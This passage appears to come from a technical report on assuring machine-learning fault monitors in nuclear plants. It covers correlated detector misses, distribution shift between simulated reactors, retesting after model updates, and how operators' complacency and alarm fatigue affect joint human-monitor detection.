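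Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the visitor finds the leaks that the model missed at least as reliably as leaks in general. The licensee should therefore test the visits on leaks that the model missed, which may be hard to collect. A leak too small to change the temperature may also leave too little water for anyone to notice. If 2% of leaks are undetectable by either the model or the visitor, the plant will miss at least 2%, four times the calculated rate.

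Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software. Developers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. Versions written by teams that never talk to each other still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly.

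### Five detectors and a vote

Adelard's 2021 report gives an example of how layers could raise reliability. In its example, five independent sensors each have a recall (detection rate) of 0.9 and a precision (the share of alerts that are real) of 0.9, and their majority verdict has a recall and precision of 0.991.

For detection, the arithmetic is right. The majority catches a fault if at least three of the five do:

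0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

The figure is right for precision only in a special case, because the probability that an alert is real depends on how common faults are as well as on the detectors. The table shows the false alarm rate at which each detector has a precision of 0.9, and the precision of a majority vote if the false alarms are also independent.

| Share of cases with a fault | Each detector's false alarm rate | Precision of the majority |
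|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.1% | over 99.99% |
| **50%** | 10% | 99.1% |
| **90%** | 90% | 90% |

The 0.991 holds when half of all cases contain a fault. In a plant, where faults are rare, the vote would in theory do even better. But false alarms often share a cause, such as a harmless change in how the crew runs a pump. If all five detectors always raised their false alarms together, the majority vote's precision in the top row would be only about 91%.

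Shared misses harm detection just as much. Suppose 90% of faults are easy and 10% are hard, and each detector misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones. Each detector still catches 90% of faults overall. The vote catches nearly all the easy faults and almost none of the hard ones, so it raises detection from 90% to only about 90.1%, rather than the 99.1% it would reach if misses were independent.

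Adelard said that a licensee would need evidence that the sensors fail independently, since all of them might miss, for example, an object that was absent from the training data. Its report also includes a table of results for software that tracks people in video. Counting each person in each frame separately, the best tracker in the table missed about 24% of appearances. If each miss had been independent, the tracker would have caught nearly everyone in most of the frames they appeared in. Instead, it lost about 22% of people for more than four-fifths of their time on screen. Looking again with the same detector, or with four others trained on the same images, may therefore catch very little that the first look missed.

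A licensee can measure how often the detectors miss the same faults by running them all on one set of faults. If five detectors each miss 10% of 500 faults and fail independently, a majority vote should miss about four. If it misses 40, the licensee should claim a detection rate of 92%, minus an allowance for sampling error, instead of the 99.1% calculated by assuming independence.

Layers are more likely to fail separately if they depend on different physical signs. A vibration model, a moisture sensor under the pump and a person who walks past have less in common than five neural networks that use the same thermometer. The backup can also be slower than the model. If a fixed temperature alarm goes off two weeks after the model should have detected a worn bearing, but still in time to stop the pump safely, the model's miss leads to an expensive repair rather than an accident. The licensee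 can then make a strong safety claim for the alarm, which engineers know how to test, and a modest one for the model.

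## Why a good test result may not hold in the plant

A monitor can have a high average detection rate in a test but still miss many faults under some operating conditions. Suppose a pump monitor detects 98% of faults at full power but only 68% at half power (invented figures). If 90% of the test faults occurred at full power, its average is 95%. The plant then starts to reduce power at night, when the grid needs less electricity, and half of its faults now occur at half power. The same monitor now detects only 83% of faults.

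A larger test of the same kind would not have prevented this, since it would only have measured the 95% more precisely. In its 2021 comment, Adelard asks for benefits that are consistent as well as reliable. To show consistency, the licensee has to produce a separate result for each condition the monitor will meet. It also has to produce a plan for untested conditions.

### Examples in place of a specification

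An engineer can write a complete specification for an ordinary bearing alarm: the horn sounds above 80°C and otherwise stays silent. A tester can check it at 79.9°C and 80.1°C and, because the logic is simple, has no reason to expect a false alarm at 60°C.

The written requirement for an ML leak monitor may be no more detailed than "detect coolant leaks". The training examples determine the rest, so Adelard argued in 2026 that the data are in effect the specification. If every example is a leak from a weld, the model may miss a leak from a valve even if the code is correct. Adelard considers this reliance on data hard to avoid, because if engineers could work out the right output for every input, they could probably write conventional software instead.

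Training data can also contain misleading clues. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to detect a hospital's name on a scan instead of the disease, because most of the positive images came from that hospital. Test images from the same hospital would contain the same clue, so the model would still score well. A weld model could fail in the same way if most of the images of flawed welds came from one camera.

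Testers can't try every input. Thirty sensors with ten possible readings each have 10³⁰ combinations. With conventional software, testers concentrate on boundary values because they can predict from the program's logic what happens in between. But AI models can fail far from any expected boundary, according to Adelard. An AI monitor that works at 40% and 60% power will probably work at 50% too, but testing it at those two levels doesn't prove that it will.

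A frozen model's failures are systematic, since an input it gets wrong today will produce the same wrong output tomorrow. But nobody can list those inputs in advance, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. A 5% miss rate then means that 5% of the faults in a particular plant produce readings that the model gets wrong. That rate can change if either the model or the plant changes.

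### How a plant departs from its training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. A nuclear plant can cause such a shift in several ways.

| Change | Example | Possible effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **New fuel cycle** | The same power now goes with slightly different coolant temperatures | False alarms on healthy equipment |
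| **Replaced sensor** | The new thermometer reads 1°C lower | Later detection of a hot bearing |
| **Ageing equipment** | A pump's normal vibration rises over the years | False alarms, or misses if developers retrain the model on the worn pump |
| **Unusual operating mode** | One of three pumps is out of service | Readings that never occurred together in training |
| **New kind of fault** | A joint leaks that has never leaked before | A miss, if the leak resembles no example |
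| **Simulated training data** | The simulator leaves out the delays of real instruments | Misses, false alarms or both |

A change in operating conditions can also affect measurements more than a fault does. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) warns that changes in a machine's speed can obscure the pattern a fault produces. If a pump vibrates twice as much at high speed as at low speed, a worn bearing that adds only 10% to the vibration may go unnoticed.

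The obvious remedy is to collect training data from every operating condition. *Predictive monitoring of asset populations in a rotating plant under operational uncertainty*, which covers a pump in a power plant, explains that this is difficult because there may be little data from each condition. Adelard also expects a model fitted to a wide range to cope better with change, but to be less accurate within a narrow range than a model fitted only to that range.

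Many tests would not reveal the problem, because developers often split one set of data into a part for training and a part for testing. For example, *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) used data from one simulator, with 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Every scenario was at 100% power, so the test included no low-power faults. According to Adelard, a good score on such a test shows that the model fits the data but not that it will behave as intended in the plant.

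### Training on one reactor and testing on another

In *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants* (2024), Wood, Montana and colleagues measured how distribution shift affects fault detection, using three simulated pressurised water reactors. They trained neural networks to detect small pipe breaks in a 3,600 MW plant that had spent its first year at reduced power. They tested the networks on a version of that plant that had run at full power in its first year and had faster pumps, and on a 50 MW plant. The table gives the share of samples each network correctly classified as normal or faulty.

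| Network | Training plant | Same plant, different history | 50 MW plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic, without adaptation** | 93.4% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| **Basic, with adaptation** | Not applicable | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| **Two that combine sensors early, with adaptation** | 94.0% and 93.2% | 91.0% and 91.3% | 89.9% and 89.6% |

On the 50 MW plant, the basic network classified almost every healthy sample as faulty, so operators would soon stop using it. On the other version of the large plant, it still recognised healthy operation but missed more breaks. If half the samples contained a break, for example, its miss rate would have risen from about 13% to about 44% with no increase in false alarms. The smaller shift is more dangerous because the crew would have no reason to suspect a problem.

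Adapting the network to the new plant recovered most of the loss. During training, the researchers also gave it readings from the new plant's normal operation and adjusted it so that data from both plants looked similar in its internal calculations. The examples of breaks still came only from the original plant. This is useful because a real plant has plenty of normal readings but few or no readings from accidents.

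Wood and colleagues could check that the adaptation worked because they could simulate breaks in the new plant. But a licensee without examples of breaks from its own plant would have to trust a simulator for the test as well.

*A Fault Diagnosis Framework for Pressurized Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) covers a harder task, in which a model had to identify the type of accident as well as detect it. The model was trained mainly on a simulated three-loop reactor and tested on a simulated AP-1000, which has a different design. A standard adaptation method was right 72.5% of the time, and the paper's improved version was right 80.5% of the time. The paper reports no score without adaptation, so the initial drop in accuracy from changing reactors is unknown. Even the improved version misclassified 13.5% of the normal samples and 32% of the samples for one type of steam generator leak.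 It also adjusted itself using unlabelled AP-1000 data that apparently included accidents, and few real plants could supply such data.

Neither experiment used readings from a real plant, and moving from a simulator to real equipment may be harder than moving between simulators. *FactoryNet* (2026) tested this move on industrial robots. It scored each detector by the chance that it rates a faulty record as more abnormal than a healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. For one fault, a change in the load on a robot arm, training on an uncalibrated simulator gave a score of 0.61. Calibrating the simulator with real examples of that fault raised the score to between 0.91 and 0.98.

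The gain applied to one fault on one robot and did not carry over to another model. For a different measurement, the error in the arm's position, the detector improved only after the researchers also simulated the timing of the real data recorder. A nuclear simulator with accurate physics can therefore still be unsuitable for training if it represents the instruments poorly.

*FactoryNet* also found that detectors trained on real faults did little better than chance on a new type of fault. A model of normal behaviour can avoid this problem if the new fault disturbs the readings enough. *GURU* (2026) describes such a model, trained only on normal data from a heat-pipe microreactor and tested with artificial disturbances. Simpler detectors also flagged many of the disturbances, and the paper calls the test a sanity check, "not a deployment-grade reactor result".

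A model can remain accurate in a new setting. *Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2026) moved models between power plants at several non-nuclear sites. The best one averaged 98.8% accuracy and still reached 97.5% at one of the less favourable sites. But a licensee can't infer from a model's original score how much accuracy it will lose in a new setting.

### The same misses every time

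Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of worn bearings, and each checks every bearing once a day. The first monitor's misses are random, so it has a 95% chance of catching tomorrow a bearing that it missed today. Only one worn bearing in 8,000 would escape three checks in a row. The second monitor always misses the same kind of wear, so it would still be missing the same 5% of bearings on the thirtieth day.

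The clustered misses also make the average detection rate depend on the mix of faults. Suppose the second monitor's blind spot is wear caused by poor lubrication, which accounts for 5% of bearing faults when the plant is new. If ageing oil lines raise that share to 20%, the monitor's detection rate falls from 95% to 80%, while the rate for the monitor with random misses stays at 95%.

Errors in the break-detection experiment clustered at the outlet of the steam generator. All three networks classified more than 93% of the samples from their training plant correctly, but two of them missed every break at the outlet. Those two raised no false alarms, so all their errors were missed breaks. The third network caught some of the outlet breaks but raised a few false alarms. Wood and colleagues suggested that the training data had too few breaks at that location, or that the simulator represented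 that part of the plant less accurately.

A licensee can look for clusters of missed faults by breaking down the results by fault type, size, location and operating mode. Even a small group can provide evidence of a cluster. If a monitor misses 5% of faults at random, the chance that it misses all three faults of one particular type is 1 in 8,000. A group with three misses out of three is therefore very likely to be a real blind spot, even if the licensee has examined dozens of groups. But the breakdown can't reveal a cluster among faults that the test left out.

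Once engineers know about a cluster of misses, it can be easier to deal with than random ones. They could add an oil-pressure alarm for the lubrication faults, or keep a person on that check. A second copy of the model would miss the same faults. Adelard notes that developers could make the copies differ somewhat by training them on different parts of the data, but they can't predict the effect and would have to repeat the tests on each version.

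### How people vary

People are less consistent than a frozen model when they see the same thing twice. The three inspectors in the 2019 weld test differed greatly, and one person's performance can change with sleep, boredom or the hour of the night. This variation makes any one shift less dependable, but the next operator may also notice a fault that the last one missed.

The team that plants faults could test whether operators miss the same ones by showing each recorded fault to several operators, and to the same operators again some weeks later. If they nearly always miss the same recordings, the crew has blind spots much like the model's. If their misses differ, the crew will find more of the lasting faults than an individual's detection rate suggests. Comparing average detection rates would hide this advantage and could unfairly favour the model.

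People also handle unfamiliar problems differently from models. A field operator who has never seen oil drip onto a hot pipe can still recognise smoke as trouble, walk closer and call a colleague. A classifier with five labels has to choose one of them unless its developers have given it a way to decline. But people don't always handle the unfamiliar well. The crews in Jung's simulator study made all their errors in the kinds of event that included more complex scenarios. A fair trial should therefore give unfamiliar faults to both the people and the model.

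### Testing one change at a time

A single set of unseen test data can differ from the training data in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference lowers the model's performance. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), on fault diagnosis in small networked devices, describes a better protocol, which keeps certain fault severities, locations and combinations, and certain types of work, out of training and tests the model on each separately. The paper recommends reporting the test on a new type of work apart from the ordinary results, because that test supports a stronger claim.

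For a pump monitor, the licensee could ask the developers to leave out all the data from one pump, one fuel cycle, one power level and one type of fault in turn. The results would show where the monitor loses the most performance and where it needs a backup.

These tests need more variety than most plants have. Suppose the monitor works well on three pumps that the developers left out. This gives only three trials of whether it will work on the next pump, however many readings each pump supplied. By the method behind the rule of three, three successes rule out only a failure rate above 63% among similar pumps.

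### A stated operating range

The licensee can limit the monitor to conditions in which it has performed well. The simplest way is to set a minimum and maximum for each input, such as reactor power between 80% and 100%, and have another system or a person take over when the plant is outside those limits. If the plant is outside them for 5% of the year, that system or person has to do the monitoring for 438 hours.

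Separate limits for each reading don't catch unfamiliar combinations of readings. For example, a flow that is normal at full power and a temperature that is normal at half power may each be within limits, even though the two never occurred together in the training data. Developers can train an out-of-range detector to recognise such combinations, but it depends on the same training data as the monitor and shares many of its weaknesses. Adelard concludes that licensees should not rely heavily on such detectors at present. It also warns against treating a model's confidence score as the probability that its answer is correct.

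Monitors that look for faults pose a further difficulty, because a fault can produce readings unlike anything in the training data. If a leak disturbs the readings so much that the detector flags them as out of range, and the software then suppresses the monitor's alerts, the crew loses that protection just when they need it. Someone should therefore investigate any out-of-range result.

Software that is good at detecting out-of-range data can also miss faults within the range. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) tested software for a space launcher on two sets of data. The software separated unfamiliar data from familiar data with 99% and 100% accuracy, but it missed 31% and 34% of the faults.

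Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) adds that it may be very hard to estimate how often a model will fail on unfamiliar data, and that an update can change that rate. It ranks a system as riskier when nobody could readily notice its failures, for instance because the output is plausible but wrong. An example would be a display that shows a leaking pump as normal.

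### Frozen models and drift checks

The plant can change even when the model is frozen to prevent unexpected changes in the software. After a sensor change or the start of a new fuel cycle, the same condition may produce different readings.

Drift checks compare recent data with the training data. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) explains that this differs from anomaly detection because a single reading can be an anomaly, but it takes many readings to show that the whole pattern has changed. Suppose a replacement thermometer reads lower than the old one by 0.2 standard deviations of the normal noise. A standard test needs about 196 independent readings, or about eight days at one an hour, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A shift of two standard deviations would need only two readings.

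A drift check measures how much the data have changed, not how much worse the monitor has become. In one comparison in the study of power plants at several sites, accuracy was 85% at the site whose data differed most from the training data, but only 72% at the training site. The licensee therefore needs to test the monitor's detection after a drift warning.

Some changes in the plant can make a monitor worse at detecting faults without altering the readings from healthy equipment. Suppose the plant switches to a bearing that runs at the same temperature but vibrates differently as it wears. A drift check on healthy readings will find nothing, and nightly replays of old faults will still produce alerts. Only real or planted faults in the new bearing would reveal that the monitor has become worse at detecting them.

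The opposite mistake is to treat a fault as harmless drift. A bearing that wears slowly will shift a pump's readings over several months. If engineers respond to the warning by retraining the model on recent data, the model will classify the worn bearing's readings as normal. They should inspect the pump before they accept its latest readings as healthy.

### Retesting after an update

When developers fix a fault in conventional software, they can often show which functions the fix affects and retest only those. Adelard expects any change to an ML model's data, algorithm or training process to require a complete retest, because the change can affect the output for any input. Even training on the same examples in a different order can significantly alter the model.

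A higher overall detection rate can hide new failures. Suppose version 1 of a monitor catches 288 of 300 test faults. Version 2 catches nine of the 12 that version 1 missed, but misses five that version 1 caught. The detection rate rises from 96% to 97.3%. If the five new misses are all coolant leaks, the licensee may still be right to reject the update. It should ask the developers to list the faults that each version caught and missed, and to explain why the new version missed any that the old one caught.

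The retest also needs new faults. Developers who see the results of every test will tend to keep the changes that improve the score, and after several rounds the model may be better at detecting those 300 faults than others in the plant. Supporting a claim of no more than 1 miss in 100 takes at least 299 trials, even if the model misses none, so four updates a year would require about 1,200 new faults. An independent team could reuse some of them if it kept the faults and the detailed results secret from the developers.

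Participants in ONR's second sandbox accepted that some changes don't need a full retest. This is compatible with Adelard's advice if the change, such as a new colour for the alert screen, doesn't affect the model or its inputs. But a new thermometer may require a full retest even if the software is unchanged, because the old test data no longer represent the plant. The licensee should estimate the cost of retesting before it buys the monitor. Adelard thinks the upkeep may be feasible only for systems whose software and surroundings will change very little.

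### What an explanation can prove

Explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. For a pump alert, the software might attribute 70% of the score to bearing temperature, 20% to vibration and 10% to flow. An engineer can check this by replacing the temperature reading with a normal value and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the explanation was wrong.

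Explanations of a model's output are useful for exposing misleading clues. If the output of a model that inspects welds depends mostly on a mark in the corner of the image, engineers know that it has learned to recognise the camera, even if it has passed every test. They can then reject the model before a new camera causes it to fail.

A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence in the model's favour. It covers one output, and the model may depend on different readings for the next fault. It also gives no physical cause, so the crew can't tell from a high temperature contribution whether the bearing is worn, short of oil or fitted with a bad sensor. Adelard goes further and says that current AI can't meaningfully explain why it produced an output. It considers explanations appropriate only if they are correct and operators can understand them.

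Developers can make part of the system easier to justify by choosing its inputs for physical reasons. For the model tested on the AP-1000, they used a map of how faults spread through a reactor to reduce 97 measurements to 19. An inspector can examine that choice without understanding the network, but not how the network uses the 19 measurements. Some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow throughout because an engineer can trace the yes-or-no questions that lead to each alert, but they may detect fewer faults. A licensee with both kinds should compare them on the same faults, since a small loss in detection may be acceptable if engineers can read the simpler model to find which faults it would miss.

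## What happens to the people who still watch or respond

An ML monitor can meet every pass mark for detection, speed and false alarms and still leave a plant worse at dealing with faults, because people still have to respond to its alerts, find the faults it misses and take over when it breaks down. In its 2021 report for ONR, Adelard asked licensees to show that the benefits of automation support these people, which they can't do by testing the model alone.

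### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can make people's work harder. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators must then check the automation and do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They still have to handle the hardest cases, but they no longer get practice from the easy ones.

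Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about people who control industrial processes. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching automatic controls an expert may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

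Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

Checking the automation is difficult for reasons other than the vigilance decrement. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they look at the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, an operator has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task. The problem has returned with AI. Adelard wrote in 2026 that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose a model's failures as they emerge.

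A pump monitor doesn't control anything, so skill at the controls matters less here than knowing what a healthy pump sounds and feels like. As an invented example, suppose a plant's pumps develop five faults a year and five crews share the rounds, so each crew finds about one fault a year. If a monitor then catches 95% of the faults, each crew will face one that the monitor missed about once in 20 years, and that fault may well be unusual.

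Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in. A licensee that wants a monitor to save labour should subtract the cost of this training from the savings.

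Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of lost skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published some figures for 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in some of their colonoscopies to help find growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, the doctors found such a growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But looking for small growths on a screen resembles inspection work more closely than flying an aircraft does.

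### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is when people check less because they have come to rely on an automatic system. Automation bias is the tendency to let the system's output replace their own judgement, either by following wrong advice or by doing nothing because no advice came. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both. It found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

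An experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993 shows how it arises. Volunteers without pilot training used a computer flight simulation in which they steered a marker by hand, managed fuel, and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to detect and fix engine malfunctions. When the system sometimes failed to react, the volunteers had to notice the malfunction on the gauges and deal with it themselves.

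For some volunteers, the system's reliability stayed constant. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between catching about 88% of malfunctions and catching about 56%. Volunteers with the constant system noticed only about a third of its failures, while those with the variable one noticed about four-fifths. Another group, whose only task was to supervise the engine gauges, caught nearly all the failures.

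The poor result occurred when the automation performed steadily and people had other work to do, and both conditions hold for a frozen ML model in a busy control room. The figures of one third and four-fifths shouldn't go into a safety case, though, because the volunteers were not professionals and their automation failed many times an hour.

If a monitor catches 95% of pump faults, a crew has good reason to check the pumps less and spend some of its time on other work. A safety case is wrong, however, if it counts the monitor as an addition to the crew's checks and assumes the crew will check as often as before. The Ringhals analysts may have been right to rely on EPRI's lid-inspection model, but once they did, they no longer provided a second full inspection.

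The first serious failure of a trusted system may be wrong advice or missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, each after a long run of correct advice. A licensee should test both. If a monitor misdiagnoses a worn bearing as a faulty sensor, the crew may replace the sensor and carry on, but if it raises no alert, they have to notice the wear unaided.

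### When people stop believing the alerts

False alarms have the opposite effect. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on another task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most of the alarms. If a crew did the same with a monitor whose alerts were real 2% of the time, it would investigate one alert in 50 and ignore nearly all the real ones, unless something made those stand out.

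Professionals don't always behave like this. In 2009 the psychologist Christopher Wickens and others analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision during live operations. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly.

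The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and had often changed a flight path before the alert. Operators have no such independent view of many plant faults. An operator alerted to early bearing wear may find nothing to see or hear at the pump, and so can't easily tell whether the alert is real. The licensee would do better to give the crew a quick second test, such as a handheld vibration meter, than to remind them to take every alert seriously.

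A delayed response can do as much harm as a dismissal. After ten false alarms from one pump, an operator may leave the eleventh until the next round. Waiting is reasonable if the cause is a worn bearing, but if it is a leak, the delay could use up all the time gained by detecting it early. The trial should therefore record whether and when someone starts to investigate each alarm.

### Licensed operators at Halden

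These experiments, and many similar studies, led human-factors specialists to expect that as automation does more of a task, people perform better in routine conditions but worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea by combining 18 studies. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and less situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening in the system). These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. An ML monitor that only raises alerts is therefore safer in this respect than one that also recommends actions, such as switching to a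 standby pump.

Researchers at the Halden project in Norway, an international programme that studies nuclear operators in full-scope simulators, did not find the same pattern. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-analysed four of the project's studies.

In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when systems failed. Process experts searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and picked out 17 probable cases. After a closer look at these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But all the operators worked with extensive automation, so the study can't show whether less automation would have left them better prepared.

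The 1998 study exposed a problem with the theory. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. A plant designer has little use for a rule that predicts performance from the level of automation if specialists can't agree on what that level is.

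The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In the first, at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. The participants worked alone, most were engineers instead of licensed operators, and they didn't have to use the computer system, so the result is weak evidence about how a crew would perform.

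The second test used licensed crews and is the best so far in a nuclear setting. The crews worked through realistic procedures with four degrees of automation, from fully manual upward. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no change in workload or in how well crews handled a failure.

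#### What failed in the test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important for a monitoring case is that the fault was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, while the computerised procedure system kept working. Because the crews still had good help, there was no reason to expect more help to make them perform worse. To test the trade-off, the researchers would have had to make the procedure system stop or give a wrong instruction.

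Their second objection is to how awareness was measured. The operators had to judge which plant measurements were important in a given situation, but someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

Contrary to the headline result, the operators also reported more difficulty with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings less weight than the performance measures. Wickens and colleagues added that the study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference, and no measure of routine performance for comparison. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion.

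Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, raised a good objection to the 2014 analysis, which is that only four of its 18 studies used participants other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell as automation increased. But Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts on a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and thought their results confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

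Some later work leaves out the dispute. Johnson (2025), for example, calls the trade-off clear and cites only the 2014 analysis. A licensee should not repeat that claim in a safety case, but it can't use the Halden results to argue that its own crew will cope, either. None of the Halden studies tested what happens when an ML monitor silently misses a fault, which is how a pump monitor is most likely to fail.

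### Showing what the automation is doing

If people lose track of what an automatic system is doing, the obvious remedy is to show them, which designers call transparency. Lecture slides from NASA raise the possibility that transparency is a "free lunch", reducing the harm from failures without giving up the benefits of automation.

In a study of process control, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) concluded that displays could offset the harm done when simple automatic controllers act on individual components without the operators' knowledge. They advised caution about extending this finding to software that behaves more like an agent.

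Experiments on automated advice partly support this. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed missions for uncrewed vehicles and had to agree or disagree with a computer's recommendations. When they had more information about the recommendations, they used the advice better, decided faster and found the work easier. Some participants also received a warning to slow down and check the display when their trust seemed misplaced, but it did not improve their accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose how much information to see worked no better than a fixed setting.

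For a pump alert, useful transparency could be a graph of the measured bearing temperature beside the temperature the model expected. An operator can check the graph against another gauge in a few seconds. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden project, Bye (2026) distinguishes explaining how a model works inside, which he thinks is probably out of reach, from explaining the reasons for its conclusion, which may be possible. The graph explains the reasons for the alert.

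To help with missed faults, the display would have to show what the monitor can't judge, such as a pump with a dead sensor or one running at a power level where nobody has tested the model. This would give field operators a reason to visit particular pumps instead of checking everything a little less often.

Bye also asks whether people who have only ever reviewed a machine's work will be able to step in. He suggests what he calls a wild idea, that an AI adviser could mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. But Bainbridge warned in 1983 that artificially frequent computer failures would destroy operators' trust in the system, and deliberate bad advice in a control room could also cause an accident. Planted faults with harmless effects keep people in practice at much lower risk, and they don't make the real alerts less trustworthy.

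### Testing people and machine together

Testing people and the monitor separately is not enough to show how well they work together. Suppose people working alone miss 10% of faults and the monitor alone misses 5% (all figures invented). A supplier who multiplies these rates to claim that together they miss only 0.5% is assuming that people still catch 90% of the faults the monitor misses and act on every correct alert.

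Now suppose that people have come to rely on the monitor and miss 80% of the faults it misses. They have also seen many false alarms, so they dismiss 10% of its correct alerts. Of 1,000 faults:

| | Monitor raises an alert | Monitor misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **People respond** | 855 | 10 |
| **People don't respond** | 95 | 40 |

The pair misses 135 faults, or 13.5%, which is worse than either of them alone. In general, if the monitor misses a share m of faults, people miss a share q of those, and they dismiss a share r of correct alerts, the pair misses

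m × q + (1 − m) × r

The formula also shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Faults the pair misses |
|---|---|
| **None** | 13.5% |
| **The monitor misses 1% instead of 5%** | 10.7% |
| **People miss 40% of the monitor's misses instead of 80%** | 11.5% |
| **People dismiss 2% of correct alerts instead of 10%** | 5.9% |

Even with a much better model, people and the monitor together do slightly worse than people alone, because most of the loss comes from people dismissing correct alerts. With the original monitor, the two together would match people alone if people dismissed about 6.3% of correct alerts. The licensee might do more good by spending the money for a better model on reducing false alarms or making real alerts easier to confirm.

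The calculation assumes that nobody ever finds a fault after its alert is dismissed. If field operators still made rounds and later found half of the 95 faults, the pair would miss 8.75%. That would still be only a little better than people alone and far above the supplier's 0.5%.

Bye asks whether analysts can assess the human and the AI separately or have to treat them as one system. For a monitor backed by people, analysts need the joint result, because q and r don't exist until the people and the monitor have worked together for some time. On the first day, people may check everything and dismiss nothing, in which case a week-long trial would measure the best the pair will ever do.

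### What to measure

#### Joint detection

The trial should compare people alone with people who have the monitor, using equally difficult faults, and should record how often the monitor alone raised a correct alert. It is hard to collect enough data to estimate q, the share of the monitor's misses that people also miss. In a trial with 200 faults, a monitor that misses 5% will miss about ten. If people also miss eight of those ten, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

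The team can get more cases in which the monitor misses a fault by planting faults of a kind that it missed in earlier tests. Each crew should get only one or two of these, because a crew that gets too many will learn that the monitor is unreliable and check more carefully than it would in service. Other crews should search for the same faults without the monitor. If they miss 50% and the crews with the monitor miss 80%, the difficulty of the faults accounts for the 50%, and reliance on the monitor probably accounts for the other 30 percentage points.

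#### Takeover time

When a monitor stops, the crew has to notice, find out what has happened since the last reliable reading, and resume the checks. Recovery time should be measured from the failure until the crew can detect a fault again, not until someone acknowledges the message that the monitor is down. Bainbridge's operators spent 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the process, so finding out what has happened can take longer than noticing that the monitor has stopped.

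A realistic test would stop the monitor without warning during a slow leak and record when the crew found it. Separate runs should cover a monitor that signals its failure, one that goes silent and one that gives wrong advice. The licensee should base its safety case on the slower crews, because an average can hide a crew that never recovered.

#### Workload

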